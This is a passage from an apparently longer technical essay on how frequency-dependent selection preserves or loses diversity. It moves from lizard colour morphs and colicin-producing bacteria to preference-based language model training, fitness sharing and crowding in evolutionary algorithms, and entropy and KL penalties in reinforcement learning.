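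Their measurements of neighbouring males fit the rock-paper-scissors cycle. In 1992, each orange neighbour reduced the number of females to which a blue male had exclusive access by 0.11 on average, but increased the number for a yellow male by 0.23. Each yellow neighbour also gave a blue male shared access equivalent to 0.25 females. These local effects are good evidence that the males' interactions drove the changes. But the researchers saw only one turn of the cycle, too little to show whether the proportions of the colours were spiralling in, circling or spiralling out.

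In *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017) used about 25 years of counts from the original population and 14 years of counts from three other outcrops. The research team had stocked those outcrops with laboratory-bred young in 1999, making a different colour most common on each. They fitted the replicator equation to the year-to-year changes and found the same rock-paper-scissors cycle. They also found that each colour did worst when it was common.

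In the model game, this amounts to subtracting a crowding penalty $c\,p_i$ from each type's payoff. The factor $1 - L$ in the equation for the product then becomes $1 - L + 2c$. With $L = 2$, any $c$ above 0.5 turns the outward spiral into an inward one. Under the payoffs that Friedman and colleagues estimated, the lizard population would reach about 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow within five to eight years, even from quite extreme starting shares. If these estimates are right, much of the lizards' stability comes from direct negative frequency dependence, which the pure game lacks.

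That calculation holds temperature and population density at their average levels. In the fitted model, changes in both move the balance point from year to year, and in many years they move it to where one colour is in danger of dying out locally. The model also uses local temperatures to predict which colours are common in different parts of the species' range. Yellow is the colour most often missing from cooler northern populations.

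### The genes behind the lizards' colours

In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) found only two alleles behind the three colours, although researchers had assumed for decades that one gene with three alleles produced them. The team compared the genomes of 44 orange and 45 blue males and traced the difference to one region next to a gene that helps make both pigments and brain chemicals. All 44 orange males had two copies of the orange version of this region, while 42 of the 45 blue males had at least one copy of the blue version. So did 16 of 20 yellow males, and the team found no version specific to yellow males.

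Corl and colleagues propose that a male with the blue allele turns yellow if he fails to win a territory. Earlier observations support this, since some yellow males turn blue late in the breeding season, usually when a territory becomes free. Field counts over 14 years also fit, because blue and yellow males tended to be common in the same years, as expected if they share an allele. Both were scarce when orange males were common.

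This discovery weakens the earlier payoff estimates, because Friedman and colleagues inferred the shares of three alleles from throat colours. It also changes the explanation of how the colours persist. Yellow cannot disappear for good while the blue allele survives, because some of its carriers in the next generation will turn yellow. Selection then acts on only two alleles. Over a wide range of yellow proportions, each allele can invade when rare, which is the condition for coexistence in the two-outcome example.

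Corl and colleagues simulated populations of 100 lizards for 1,000 generations, using payoffs from field studies. With three alleles, 91% of the populations lost at least one, compared with only 3% when there were two alleles and a fixed 40% of carriers of the blue allele turned yellow. If the proportion turning yellow is too low, the orange allele takes over. In nature, populations have lost the three-colour system eight times, but it has lasted for millions of years elsewhere. The lizards therefore illustrate circular competition well, but they are a poor example of three inherited types that preserve one another.

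### Bacteria on plates, in flasks and in mice

In the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all three types are inherited. Some strains produce a colicin, a toxin that kills related bacteria that are sensitive to it. Sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones because the mutations that keep the toxin out also interfere with nutrient uptake. Resistant cells outgrow producers because making the toxin slows the producers' growth.

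Biologists at Stanford and Yale grew the three strains together in 2002. In shaken flasks of liquid, cells from the whole population could meet. On solid plates, cells mostly affected their neighbours. Each day the researchers pressed a plate onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which copied the spatial pattern. For other plates, they scrambled the pattern by pressing the old plate down several times at different angles. They ran each treatment three times, and each run lasted a week, or about 66 bacterial generations.

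All three strains stayed abundant on the undisturbed plates. In the flasks, the sensitive strain fell below the detection limit within about a day and the producers within about five days, leaving only the resistant strain. The game predicts this order because once the producers have killed the sensitive cells, no remaining strain can outcompete the resistant one. The scrambled plates gave almost the same result as the flasks, so mixing caused the losses rather than the difference between liquid and solid food.

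A week is a short test of coexistence, but the researchers had reason to stop then because the sensitive strain had produced many resistant mutants of its own. In their computer model, the three strains coexisted for far longer under a wide range of conditions if cells interacted only with their neighbours, but did not coexist under any of the conditions tested if every cell could interact with every other. Even with local interaction, strains died out if the disadvantage of being resistant was too large or too small.

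In 2004, two Yale biologists tested the same cycle in living mice. They housed the mice in threes, each starting with a different strain in its gut. They ran 12 cages with one colicin and 12 with another, and sampled the mice's droppings to see which strain was dominant. With the first colicin, the dominant strain changed at least 98 times over 12 weeks. Producers tended to displace sensitive cells, resistant cells tended to displace producers, and sensitive cells tended to displace resistant ones, all with statistical support.

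With the second colicin, the sensitive strain disappeared before the researchers could test whether it would displace the resistant one. They later added a mouse carrying sensitive bacteria to each cage, and the sensitive strain took over in 11 of 16 mice that had carried resistant bacteria. This result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The mouse experiment supports the idea that the three strains beat one another in a circle, but not that this preserves diversity for long. Individual mice usually carried one dominant strain at a time, and by the seventh week of the first experiment the producers remained in only two cages. Strains vanished quickly from single mice, more slowly from cages and most slowly from the whole set of cages. Yet all three types occur in wild populations, which contain many more hosts than a cage of three mice.

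### What local interaction adds

When interaction is local, different places can be at different stages of the cycle. On the undisturbed plates, resistant cells advanced into patches of producers, and producers advanced into patches of sensitive cells. A strain losing ground in one place was gaining it in another, and could return to places it had lost.

A little migration can stop the outward spiral in the same way. In a patch full of rock with $L = 2$, scissors shrink at a rate of 2. If migrants replace 1% of the patch per unit of time, and a third of them are scissors, scissors settle at about 0.17% of the patch instead of shrinking without limit. In a patch of 10,000, that is about 17 individuals, enough to spread once paper has taken over from rock.

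This works only if migrants can bring scissors from other patches. If all the patches are at the same stage, migrants bring more of what is already there. Schreiber and Killingback (2013) studied linked patches of this kind, where differences between places can help the types coexist. Such differences can disappear, as they did among the lizard outcrops. The cycles there began at different stages but were in step within ten generations, which Friedman and colleagues attribute to shared weather.

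*Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games* (Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey, 2007) considers organisms that move, as most animals and many bacteria do. Local interaction protects diversity, but enough movement can endanger it by turning a patchwork into a well-mixed population, like the one on the scrambled plates.

Staying in place has another benefit for toxin producers. *Spatial structure*, a review of research on microbial communities, explains that in a well-mixed liquid, cells that make no toxin share the benefits when producers kill their competitors. On a surface, the toxin clears the ground around the producers, and they can grow into the space themselves. Local interaction therefore changes the payoffs as well as keeping the patches unsynchronised.

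### Training on comparisons between answers

People's preferences between answers can also form a cycle, in which they prefer answer 1 to answer 2, answer 2 to answer 3 and answer 3 to answer 1. Language model trainers usually turn human comparisons into a reward model, which gives each answer to a prompt a single score. The standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, calculates the chance that people prefer one answer to another from the difference between the two answers' scores. No set of scores can represent a cycle, because answer 1 would have to score higher than itself.

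Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the comparisons instead. They train a model to estimate $P(i \succ j)$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$. When a policy competes against its own answers, the payoff to answer $i$ is its average chance of winning:

$$f_i(p) = \sum_j p_j\,P(i \succ j)$$

This payoff changes as the policy changes, so it is frequency-dependent. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

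The example has three answers and three equal groups of people. The first group prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent between the answers in the other two pairs. Overall, people choose 2 over 1, 1 over 3 and 3 over 2, each with probability 2/3. Social choice theorists call such a circle of majorities a Condorcet cycle. The Nash equilibrium uses each answer a third of the time.

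If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium shifts slightly, to 35% each for answers 1 and 2 and 30% for answer 3. A reward model gives answer 1 a slightly higher score than the others, so maximising the score produces answer 1 every time. If the first group were slightly larger than the others instead, the reward-maximising policy would switch to answer 2.

Training may not reach an equilibrium that uses all three answers, even when one exists. If one answer wins with probability 2/3, the other wins with probability 1/3, so the winner is as far above one half as the loser is below it. Preference training of this kind therefore always corresponds to $L = 1$. Under the replicator equation, a policy trained against itself would circle the equilibrium for ever, and with finite steps it can spiral outwards. The same problem affects game-playing agents trained against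 one another.

Munos and colleagues note that with many standard methods only the average of all past policies is sure to converge, while the current policy may keep oscillating. Storing many copies of a large language model is expensive, so they want the current policy itself to settle. They subtract a penalty from each answer's payoff:

$$\tau \log \frac{p_i}{\mu_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the answer's probability under a fixed reference policy, usually the model before this training, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as an answer becomes more common, which adds the direct negative frequency dependence that the circle lacks. With this penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy. They prove that after $T$ steps the policy's distance from the equilibrium is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$,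 so a penalty ten times weaker makes this bound a hundred times larger.

This proof assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately, but in a neural network the probabilities all depend on the same parameters. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses a more realistic setting and proves that a simple form of training a model against itself converges there too. It also finds that this method may be unstable and proposes a more stable version.

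Munos and colleagues also tried their method on summarising text. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the best Nash-MD model to one trained with a reward model in about 60% of comparisons. They warn that the two approaches are hard to compare fairly, because one uses a preference model and the other a reward model, and the results also depend on the quality of each learnt model. The win rate also doesn't measure how varied the summaries were.

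### When a majority preference removes the other answer

Without a cycle, comparing answers does not preserve diversity. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B and 40% prefer B to A. If the policy gives A with probability $p$, the payoffs are

$$f_A = 0.5\,p + 0.6\,(1-p) = 0.6 - 0.1\,p$$

$$f_B = 0.4\,p + 0.5\,(1-p) = 0.5 - 0.1\,p$$

Answer A's payoff falls as A spreads, which is negative frequency dependence. But B's payoff falls by the same amount, because A is the harder opponent for both answers, so A's payoff stays 0.1 higher than B's whatever their shares. Under the replicator equation, a policy that starts with only 1% A reaches an even split after about 46 units of time and 99% A after about 92. B eventually disappears even though 40% of people prefer it.

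A Condorcet winner is an answer that a majority prefers to every alternative. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that whenever there is one, the only Nash equilibrium is to give that answer every time. This holds even if other answers form a cycle. If a fourth answer beats each member of a three-answer cycle with probability 0.51, it earns 0.51 against any mixture of the three. A policy's average payoff against itself is always 0.5, so the fourth answer spreads until it is the only one left.

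Diversity therefore depends on how often no answer beats all the others. If a fair coin toss decided the majority between each pair of answers, three answers would form a cycle a quarter of the time, and ten answers would include one that beats all the others (a Condorcet winner) only about 2% of the time. People often agree that some answers are better than others, so real majorities are less random and Condorcet winners should be more common.

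*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) treats giving only the Condorcet winner as a natural requirement for a well-aligned model, and requires a mixture of answers only when no winner exists. This makes sense if a model should give the answer most people prefer, but it poorly represents a population split 60 to 40. Munos and colleagues argue that their method better reflects the diversity of human preferences, but their argument does not apply to such a split.

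The penalty for moving away from the reference policy can keep B in use, but B's share has little to do with how many people prefer it. If the reference policy gives the two answers equally often, the ratio of A to B at equilibrium is $e^{0.1/\tau}$, so B keeps about 27% when $\tau = 0.1$ and about 0.005% when $\tau = 0.01$. B's share matches its 40% support only when $\tau$ is close to 0.25, and a different reference policy would change that value of $\tau$.

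## Fitness sharing in evolutionary algorithms

Fitness sharing, a method from evolutionary computing, ties an outcome's share directly to its reward, unlike the penalty in preference training. Similar outcomes divide a fixed reward among themselves, much as the males in Fisher's argument divide a fixed total of children.

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, such as antenna designs or computer programs. It scores each candidate with a fitness function and favours the better ones as parents. It makes new candidates by changing a parent at random (mutation) or combining two parents (crossover), and old and new candidates compete for a limited number of places. Repeating this raises the population's fitness but also makes its members more alike, because the descendants of a few good candidates fill most of the places. When several candidates are equally good,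 chance decides which leaves descendants. Sudholt (2018), in *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*, describes the result as premature convergence, in which the population collapses to near-copies of one solution before exploring the alternatives properly.

### Dividing fitness among neighbours

The standard remedy comes from Goldberg and Richardson (1987), in *Genetic Algorithms with Sharing for Multimodalfunction Optimization*, who built on an earlier idea of John Holland's. The algorithm divides each individual's raw fitness $f_i$ by a count of how many similar individuals the population contains:

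$$f_i' = \frac{f_i}{\sum_j \text{sh}(d_{ij})}, \qquad \text{sh}(d) = \begin{cases} 1 - (d/\sigma)^\alpha & \text{if } d < \sigma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between individuals $i$ and $j$, and $\sigma$ is the radius within which they share fitness. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly sharing fades with distance, and most users set it to 1. The sum includes the individual itself, so an individual with no neighbours keeps its full fitness. Suppose $\alpha = 1$, $\sigma = 10$, and an individual of fitness 10 has one exact copy and one neighbour at distance 5. Its count is $1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5$, so its shared fitness is $10 / 2.5 = 4$.

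The user must also decide how to measure distance. Genotypic distance compares the encodings, for example by counting the bits in which two strings differ. Phenotypic distance compares what the encodings stand for, such as the dimensions of two designs.

### Two peaks and thirty individuals

Suppose a problem has two peaks, of heights 10 and 5, that are further apart than the sharing radius, and 30 individuals are divided between them. If 15 are on each peak, those on the tall peak have a shared fitness of $10/15 = 0.67$ and those on the low peak $5/15 = 0.33$, so the tall peak gains members. If 29 are on the tall peak, each gets 0.34, while the one on the low peak gets 5. Shared fitness is equal, at 0.5, when 20 are on the tall peak and 10 on the low one.

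The numbers follow the heights of the peaks. For any set of separate peaks with heights $r_i$, the shares at equilibrium are

$$p_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}$$

An algorithm that chooses parents in proportion to shared fitness reaches this balance very quickly. The individuals on the tall peak always have a combined shared fitness of 10, however many there are, and those on the low peak always have 5. So as long as each peak has at least one individual, the expected numbers in the next generation are 20 and 10, whatever the current split.

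The average raw fitness at this equilibrium is $(20 \times 10 + 10 \times 5)/30 = 8.3$. It would be 10 if everyone were on the tall peak, so spreading out lowers the average. As in the earlier two-outcome example, selection does not maximise the average.

In the running example with rewards of 1, 1 and 0.5, the subtracted crowding penalty excluded the third outcome unless the penalty was strong. Sharing instead gives the three outcomes 40%, 40% and 20% of the population, because a lone individual at the third outcome keeps the full 0.5 while individuals at the other two split each reward many ways. Sinha and colleagues' remedy applies the same rule to a policy by dividing each reward by the outcome's probability.

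### Proofs on a function with two opposite optima

Much of the theory concerns a test function called TwoMax. A candidate is a string of $n$ bits, and its fitness is the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger. The two optima are the all-ones and all-zeros strings. Reaching either is easy, since single-bit changes lead uphill, but keeping both is hard because they differ in every bit.

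Sudholt collects the results for a simple algorithm that makes one child per step. The algorithm picks a random parent, copies it and flips each bit with probability $1/n$. The child then replaces one of the worst members of the population if it is at least as fit.

Without a diversity mechanism, this algorithm usually loses all the strings on one slope. Suppose it finds the string of all zeros first. With 100 bits, about 37% of that string's children are exact copies, and these displace the less fit strings on the other slope. Once the whole population consists of all-zero strings, a mutation would have to flip all 100 bits to reach the other optimum, which has a probability of $10^{-200}$. The chance of finding both optima in any realistic time tends to zero as the string length $n$ grows, as long as the population is small relative to $n/\log n$.

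Banning exact duplicates doesn't solve this, because the population fills up with different strings that are each one or two bits away from the same optimum.

Sharing works much better. With distance measured by the difference in the number of ones and a radius of $n/2$, any population of three or more finds both optima in expected time at most proportional to $N n \log n$, where $N$ is the population size. This holds even if every string starts on the same slope, because crowding near the top eventually pushes one string back down.

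Suppose a population of 100-bit strings consists of two all-zero strings and one string with 10 ones, and the string with 10 ones produces a child with 11. Their raw fitnesses are 100, 100, 90 and 89. The sharing counts are 3.58 for the first three and 3.54 for the child, which is slightly further from the all-zero strings. The string with 10 ones therefore has a shared fitness of 25.140 and its child 25.141, so the algorithm discards the parent and keeps the child, despite the child's lower raw fitness. Repeated steps of this kind move the outlying string down the slope until it reaches the other slope and climbs it.

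A population of two is too small for fitness sharing to find both optima reliably. If both strings start on the same slope, they don't create enough crowding to drive one away, and more than half of all runs end with both at the same optimum. *On the benefits and risks of using fitness sharing for multimodal optimisation* (Oliveto, Sudholt and Zarges, 2019) reports that only 23% of 1,000 runs with two 100-bit strings found both optima.

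The result also depends on how many children the algorithm makes before it chooses the survivors. Oliveto and colleagues measured these success rates:

| Population size | 1 child per step | 2 children | 5 children | 10 children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74% |

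Runs always succeeded when the number of children was below half the population size (rounded down), and almost always failed when there were at least as many children as parents.

The failures come from scoring all individuals before removing any. Suppose the two parents are a string with 80 zeros and one with 75 ones, far enough apart not to share fitness. If each produces one copy, the shared fitnesses are 40, 40, 37.5 and 37.5. The two best are both on the first slope, so the population loses the second. If the first parent produces two copies and the second produces one, the shared fitnesses are 26.7 on the first slope and 37.5 on the second, so the population loses the fitter slope because too many offspring were produced there. Oliveto and colleagues show that a population of two with six or more offspring can lose an optimum it has already found, because strings one bit away from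 it can have a higher shared fitness.

The algorithm can avoid this by comparing whole sets of possible survivors and keeping the set with the largest total shared fitness. In the example with two copies, keeping both strings from the first slope gives a total of $40 + 40 = 80$, while keeping one from each slope gives $80 + 75 = 155$. With one child per step, this version provably finds both optima even with a population of two. But the number of possible sets grows very fast, reaching about 138 billion with 20 parents and 20 children.

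### What the radius must get right

The proofs for sharing depend on knowing that only the number of ones matters and that $n/2$ is the smallest radius that distinguishes the two slopes. When Oliveto and colleagues measured distance by the number of differing bits instead and kept the radius at 50, populations of five or more failed in all 100 runs, even with one child per step. Two random 100-bit strings already differ in about 50 bits, so almost no individuals shared fitness at the start. With a radius of 100, success rates with one child per step rose again to at least 98% for populations of ten or more.

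On a real problem, the user rarely knows how far apart the good solutions are. Sareni and Krähenbühl (1998), in *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited*, consider this the method's major flaw. They also point out that using one radius for the whole population assumes the peaks are roughly equally spaced. If the radius is too small, individuals crowded on the tall peak can avoid the penalty by spreading out slightly, as the near-duplicates did on TwoMax. If it is too large, individuals on separate peaks lower each other's fitness.

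The two-peak example shows the effect of such an overlap. Let $s$ be the value of the sharing function between the peaks, so that each individual on one peak counts as $s$ of an individual on the other. Setting the shared fitnesses equal gives

$$\frac{n_{10}}{n_5} = \frac{2 - s}{1 - 2s}$$

With no overlap, the ratio is 2 to 1. At $s = 0.25$ it is 3.5 to 1, with about seven individuals on the low peak. At $s = 0.4$ it is 8 to 1, with about three. At $s = 0.5$ the low peak has no individuals left. In general, the lower of two peaks keeps its population only if $s$ is smaller than the ratio of its height to that of the taller one. With $\alpha = 1$, the low peak in this example loses its population when the radius is at least twice the distance between the peaks.

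In *The Nature of Niching*, Horn (1997) mapped this boundary between coexistence and takeover for two niches and found that sharing gets worse gradually as the overlap and the difference in fitness grow. Horn therefore thinks that critics overstate the need to know the niches in advance. The formula supports this for peaks of similar height, which can coexist despite considerable overlap, but a low peak next to a much taller one can survive only if they overlap very little.

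Even with the right radius, a small population can lose peaks by chance. Sareni and Krähenbühl tested sharing on a function with five peaks of heights 1, 0.948, 0.770, 0.503 and 0.250. In a population of 30, the lowest peak should hold about two individuals. If the algorithm filled each place by an independent random draw, this peak would have an 11% chance of getting no individuals in any one generation and would probably be gone within seven generations. Sareni and Krähenbühl switched off mutation, so a lost peak was hard to recover. With 30 individuals and 30 generations, two of the three selection methods they tried failed to keep all five peaks. Stochastic universal selection was the most reliable, because it spaces its draws evenly and so keeps each individual's number of offspring close to the number expected from its fitness.

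Sharing also sends individuals to poor peaks. If a problem has one peak of height 10 and 50 peaks of height 1, only a sixth of the population ends up on the highest peak, and the average raw fitness is 2.5. The split also depends on the zero point of the fitness scale. Adding 100 to every score in the two-peak example changes the heights to 110 and 105, and the population divides almost evenly. Under the replicator equation with fixed rewards, adding a constant to every reward makes no difference.

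Raising fitness to a power before sharing it reduces the waste of individuals on low peaks. With peaks of heights 10 and 5, squaring fitness changes the split of individuals from 20 and 10 to 24 and 6, and raises the average raw fitness from 8.3 to 9. The fourth power leaves about two individuals on the low peak, few enough to be lost by chance. Sareni and Krähenbühl warn that too high a power lets a few very fit individuals take over, and recommend changing the power gradually during the search.

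### Restricting who competes with whom

Other methods restrict which individuals compete with each other, without changing their payoffs. In the crowding method that Kenneth De Jong introduced in 1975, a child replaces the most similar member of a small random sample of the population. If the sample contains no close relative, the child replaces an individual from another peak. Deterministic crowding, a later version, avoids this by making each child compete with its own parent.

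With mutation alone, deterministic crowding amounts to running many separate searches in parallel. On TwoMax, each of the $N$ lines of descent climbs to one optimum or the other with equal probability, so the population finds both with probability at least $1 - 2^{1-N}$. This bound is 50% for two lines and 99.8% for ten. In the two-peak example, if each peak attracts half of the starting points, about 15 individuals end up on each, and the average raw fitness is 7.5. The height of a peak doesn't affect how many individuals end up there, because individuals on different peaks never compete.

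Rarity brings no advantage under this method. The low peak survives because competition is local, which is also why the bacterial strains survived on undisturbed plates. Nothing restores a peak that has lost its members, and the collapse argument still applies to competition within each line.

Casas (2015), in *Genetic Algorithms for multimodal optimization*, reports that crowding is the only technique in this field whose general effectiveness most researchers accept. Its effectiveness still depends on the variant and its settings. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt (2022), in *Runtime Analysis of Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation*, studied a method in which a child competes with the most similar member of a random sample. They prove that it finds both optima of TwoMax if the sample is large enough, but that a small sample lets solutions on one slope take over the population.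 They also list a failure of probabilistic crowding, in which the fitter of two competitors is only more likely to win. A child with fitness 81 beats a parent with fitness 80 in only about 50.3% of contests, so the population's fitness hardly improves.

In *Evolutionary Multimodal Optimization*, Wong (2015) compared ten algorithms on the design of an optical grating. Two versions of fitness sharing found no acceptable designs in 50 runs, while four of the five crowding methods found more than 40 distinct ones on average. But Wong set the sharing radius to 1,000 and counted designs as distinct if they were more than 0.1 apart. Much of the difference may therefore come from a badly chosen radius, a mistake users could easily make on an unfamiliar problem.

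*A clearing procedure as a niching method for genetic algorithms* (Petrowski) introduced clearing, which lies between sharing and crowding. The best individual within a radius, the winner, keeps its full fitness however many neighbours it has, and the neighbours get zero. A user can also allow several winners per niche. *Investigating the effects Diversity Mechanisms have on Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic Environments* (Hughes, 2016) describes the ideal result as an even split of the population between peaks, whereas sharing puts more individuals on higher peaks. Whether clearing produces an even split depends on how the algorithm chooses parents. If it chooses them in proportion to fitness, a winner with fitness 10 still has twice as many offspring as one with fitness 5.

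Clearing finds both optima of TwoMax because the individuals with zero fitness drift at random and eventually cross to the other slope. When each niche has one winner, the proof requires a population of at least $n^2/4$, or 225 for 30-bit strings. Much smaller populations also succeeded at that length in the experiments in *On the Runtime Analysis of the Clearing Diversity-Preserving Mechanism* (2018), so the requirement probably comes more from the method of proof than from the algorithm.

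MAP-Elites (2015) replaces the radius with a grid. The user chooses a few features, such as a program's length and running time, and divides each into ranges. Each combination of ranges is a cell that holds at most one candidate. As *DéjàQ* (2026) explains, the algorithm repeatedly picks a stored candidate, changes it and works out which cell the new candidate belongs to. The new candidate is stored if the cell is empty or if it is fitter than the candidate already there, which it replaces. *GAE* (2026) notes that the total fitness over all filled cells can therefore never fall, so the archive can't lose a peak by chance, as a population under fitness sharing can.

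The grid can also direct most of the search to poor solutions. If 100 cells are full and only one contains a good solution, an algorithm that picks parents evenly across cells will pick about 99% of them from the other cells. The user must also choose features that separate the solutions worth keeping, which takes the same kind of knowledge as choosing a radius.

### Feature selection and program search in 2025 and 2026

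Some new work still uses sharing itself. *MOELIGA* (Vignolo and Gerard, 2026) combines it with crowding to select small sets of informative variables for machine learning. In *LLM Driven Design of Continuous Optimization Problems with Controllable High-level Properties* (2026), Skvorc, van Stein and colleagues use a language model to write test problems for optimisation algorithms. They reduce the score of any problem that resembles others in the population, and found that this made the problems more varied. They set the sharing radius from the average distance between members of the population, so the user doesn't have to guess it. They make 16 children from 8 parents, a ratio at which sharing always failed on TwoMax, but losing a group matters less to them because they want a library of problems from many runs.

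Grid archives are more common in program search, where a language model rewrites programs and an automatic test scores the results. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, uses MAP-Elites, as does the open-source OpenEvolve. *RankEvolve* (2026), which searches for better ways to rank documents, arranges programs by code length and how much their text differs from the rest of the population. The second feature depends on which other programs are present, so the grid is partly frequency-dependent. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) gives a separate grid to each of several islands, subpopulations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Algebraic T-Count Optimization* (2026), which looks for cheaper quantum circuits, also makes a program less likely to become a parent the more offspring it has had. *DéjàQ* uses a grid to evolve mathematical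 and other checkable problems for training a language model.

*RankEvolve* justifies its grid by arguing that a search that always rewrites the best program would quickly stagnate. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested this with more than 3.1 million model outputs in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. They started with this greedy search and added the parts of OpenEvolve one at a time, using four language models on three mathematical problems. Occasionally rewriting a random earlier program instead of the best one helped in some cases and hurt in others. Adding MAP-Elites and islands did not consistently improve results, and the full OpenEvolve-style versions generally did worse than simpler ones.

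This is strong evidence against relying on a grid archive to find a better single solution, at least on problems of this kind and with models of up to 120 billion parameters. Hernandez, Lalejini and Dolson (2021) point out in *What can phylogenetic metrics tell us about useful diversity in evolutionary algorithms?* that a diversity method can fail by not maintaining diversity or by maintaining a kind that doesn't help solve the problem. Either failure could explain this result. For example, programs of different lengths may all use the same idea. Gupta and colleagues also scored each method by the best result of five runs, so a method that found several different good solutions got no credit for the others.

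## Entropy bonuses and rewards for rarely visited states

Fitness sharing divides a reward among similar outcomes. In reinforcement learning, a more common way to keep a policy varied is to add a bonus for the entropy of its distribution:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability. With $n$ outcomes, it reaches its maximum of $\log n$ when all are equally likely. Adding $\beta$ times the entropy to the average reward gives

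$$\sum_i p_i r_i + \beta H(p) = \sum_i p_i\,(r_i - \beta \log p_i)$$

The objective with an entropy bonus is an average in which outcome $i$, with probability $p_i$, earns $r_i - \beta \log p_i$. The entropy bonus is therefore a frequency-dependent payoff that falls as an outcome becomes more common. At $\beta = 0.1$, an outcome with probability 50% receives a bonus of 0.07, while one with probability 1% receives 0.46.

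### The equilibrium under an entropy bonus

Under the replicator equation, the shares stop changing when every outcome earns the same payoff $c$. Setting $r_i - \beta \log p_i = c$ and requiring the shares to add up to one gives

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_k e^{r_k/\beta}}$$

If one outcome's reward exceeds another's by 1, the odds in its favour are $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 to 1 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$. Every outcome keeps a nonzero share, because the bonus grows without limit as a share approaches zero. But a few thousand samples will probably not include an outcome with a share of one in 22,000.

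In the running example with rewards of 1, 1 and 0.5, the equilibrium shares are 42%, 42% and 16% at $\beta = 0.5$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the third outcome keeps only 0.3%. The two tied outcomes get equal shares whatever the value of $\beta$, but a small $\beta$ makes them slow to get there. Under the replicator equation, the log-ratio $x = \log(p_1/p_2)$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (r_1 - r_2) - \beta x$$

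so its distance from equilibrium shrinks as $e^{-\beta t}$. At $\beta = 0.001$, correcting about two thirds of an imbalance takes 1,000 units of time.

Fitness sharing between separate peaks is a special case of this formula. If each reward is the logarithm of a peak's height and $\beta = 1$, the shares are proportional to the heights. Raising fitness to the fourth power before sharing it corresponds to $\beta = 1/4$.

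### A penalty for leaving the reference model

An entropy bonus alone works poorly for language models, because they can produce far more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose one answer has reward 1 and a million others have reward 0. At $\beta = 0.1$, the right answer is 22,000 times as likely as any particular wrong one, but it gets only about 2% of the probability.

Trainers therefore usually penalise the policy for moving away from a reference model, as Munos and colleagues did in preference training. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/a_i)$, where $a_i$ is the reference model's probability for outcome $i$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Without the penalty, a model rewarded only for avoiding toxic text could end up repeating a single nonsensical but harmless sequence, as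 Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) explain in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*.

With the penalty, outcome $i$ earns

$$r_i - \beta \log\frac{p_i}{a_i} = (r_i + \beta \log a_i) - \beta \log p_i$$

This is the entropy bonus again, plus a fixed reward for outcomes that the reference model already favours. The equilibrium becomes

$$p_i^* = \frac{a_i\,e^{r_i/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_k a_k\,e^{r_k/\beta}$$

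Korbak and colleagues prove that this distribution also maximises the penalised objective. Substituting $p^*$ into the objective turns it into $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $p$ from $p^*$, which is largest when $p = p^*$. Training with the penalty therefore means matching a target distribution. They also show that the training program can treat the current payoffs as constants, even though they change with the policy. Differentiating the payoffs would only add a term proportional to the change in the sum of all the probabilities, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one.

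### What a small penalty preserves

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train one model to write plausible reasoning errors and another to detect them. They give both models a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, and argue that this avoids collapse because every outcome the reference model can produce keeps some probability at the optimum.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, show how little that guarantees. For any two outcomes, the target satisfies

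$$\log\frac{p_1^*}{p_2^*} = \log\frac{a_1}{a_2} + \frac{r_1 - r_2}{\beta}$$

A common setting is reportedly $\beta = 0.001$. If the reference model gives two answers the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the target distribution at this setting makes the higher-reward answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. A policy that matches this target will in practice produce only the higher-reward answer.

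The target is also a point on the path that selection follows without any penalty. Under the replicator equation with fixed rewards, each starting share is multiplied by $e^{r_i t}$, so a population that starts at the reference model reaches this target at time $1/\beta$. A penalty with $\beta = 0.001$ holds the policy where unpenalised selection would have taken it after 1,000 units of time. Selection causes the collapse and a weak penalty stops it too late, although the paper's title suggests that the penalty is the cause.

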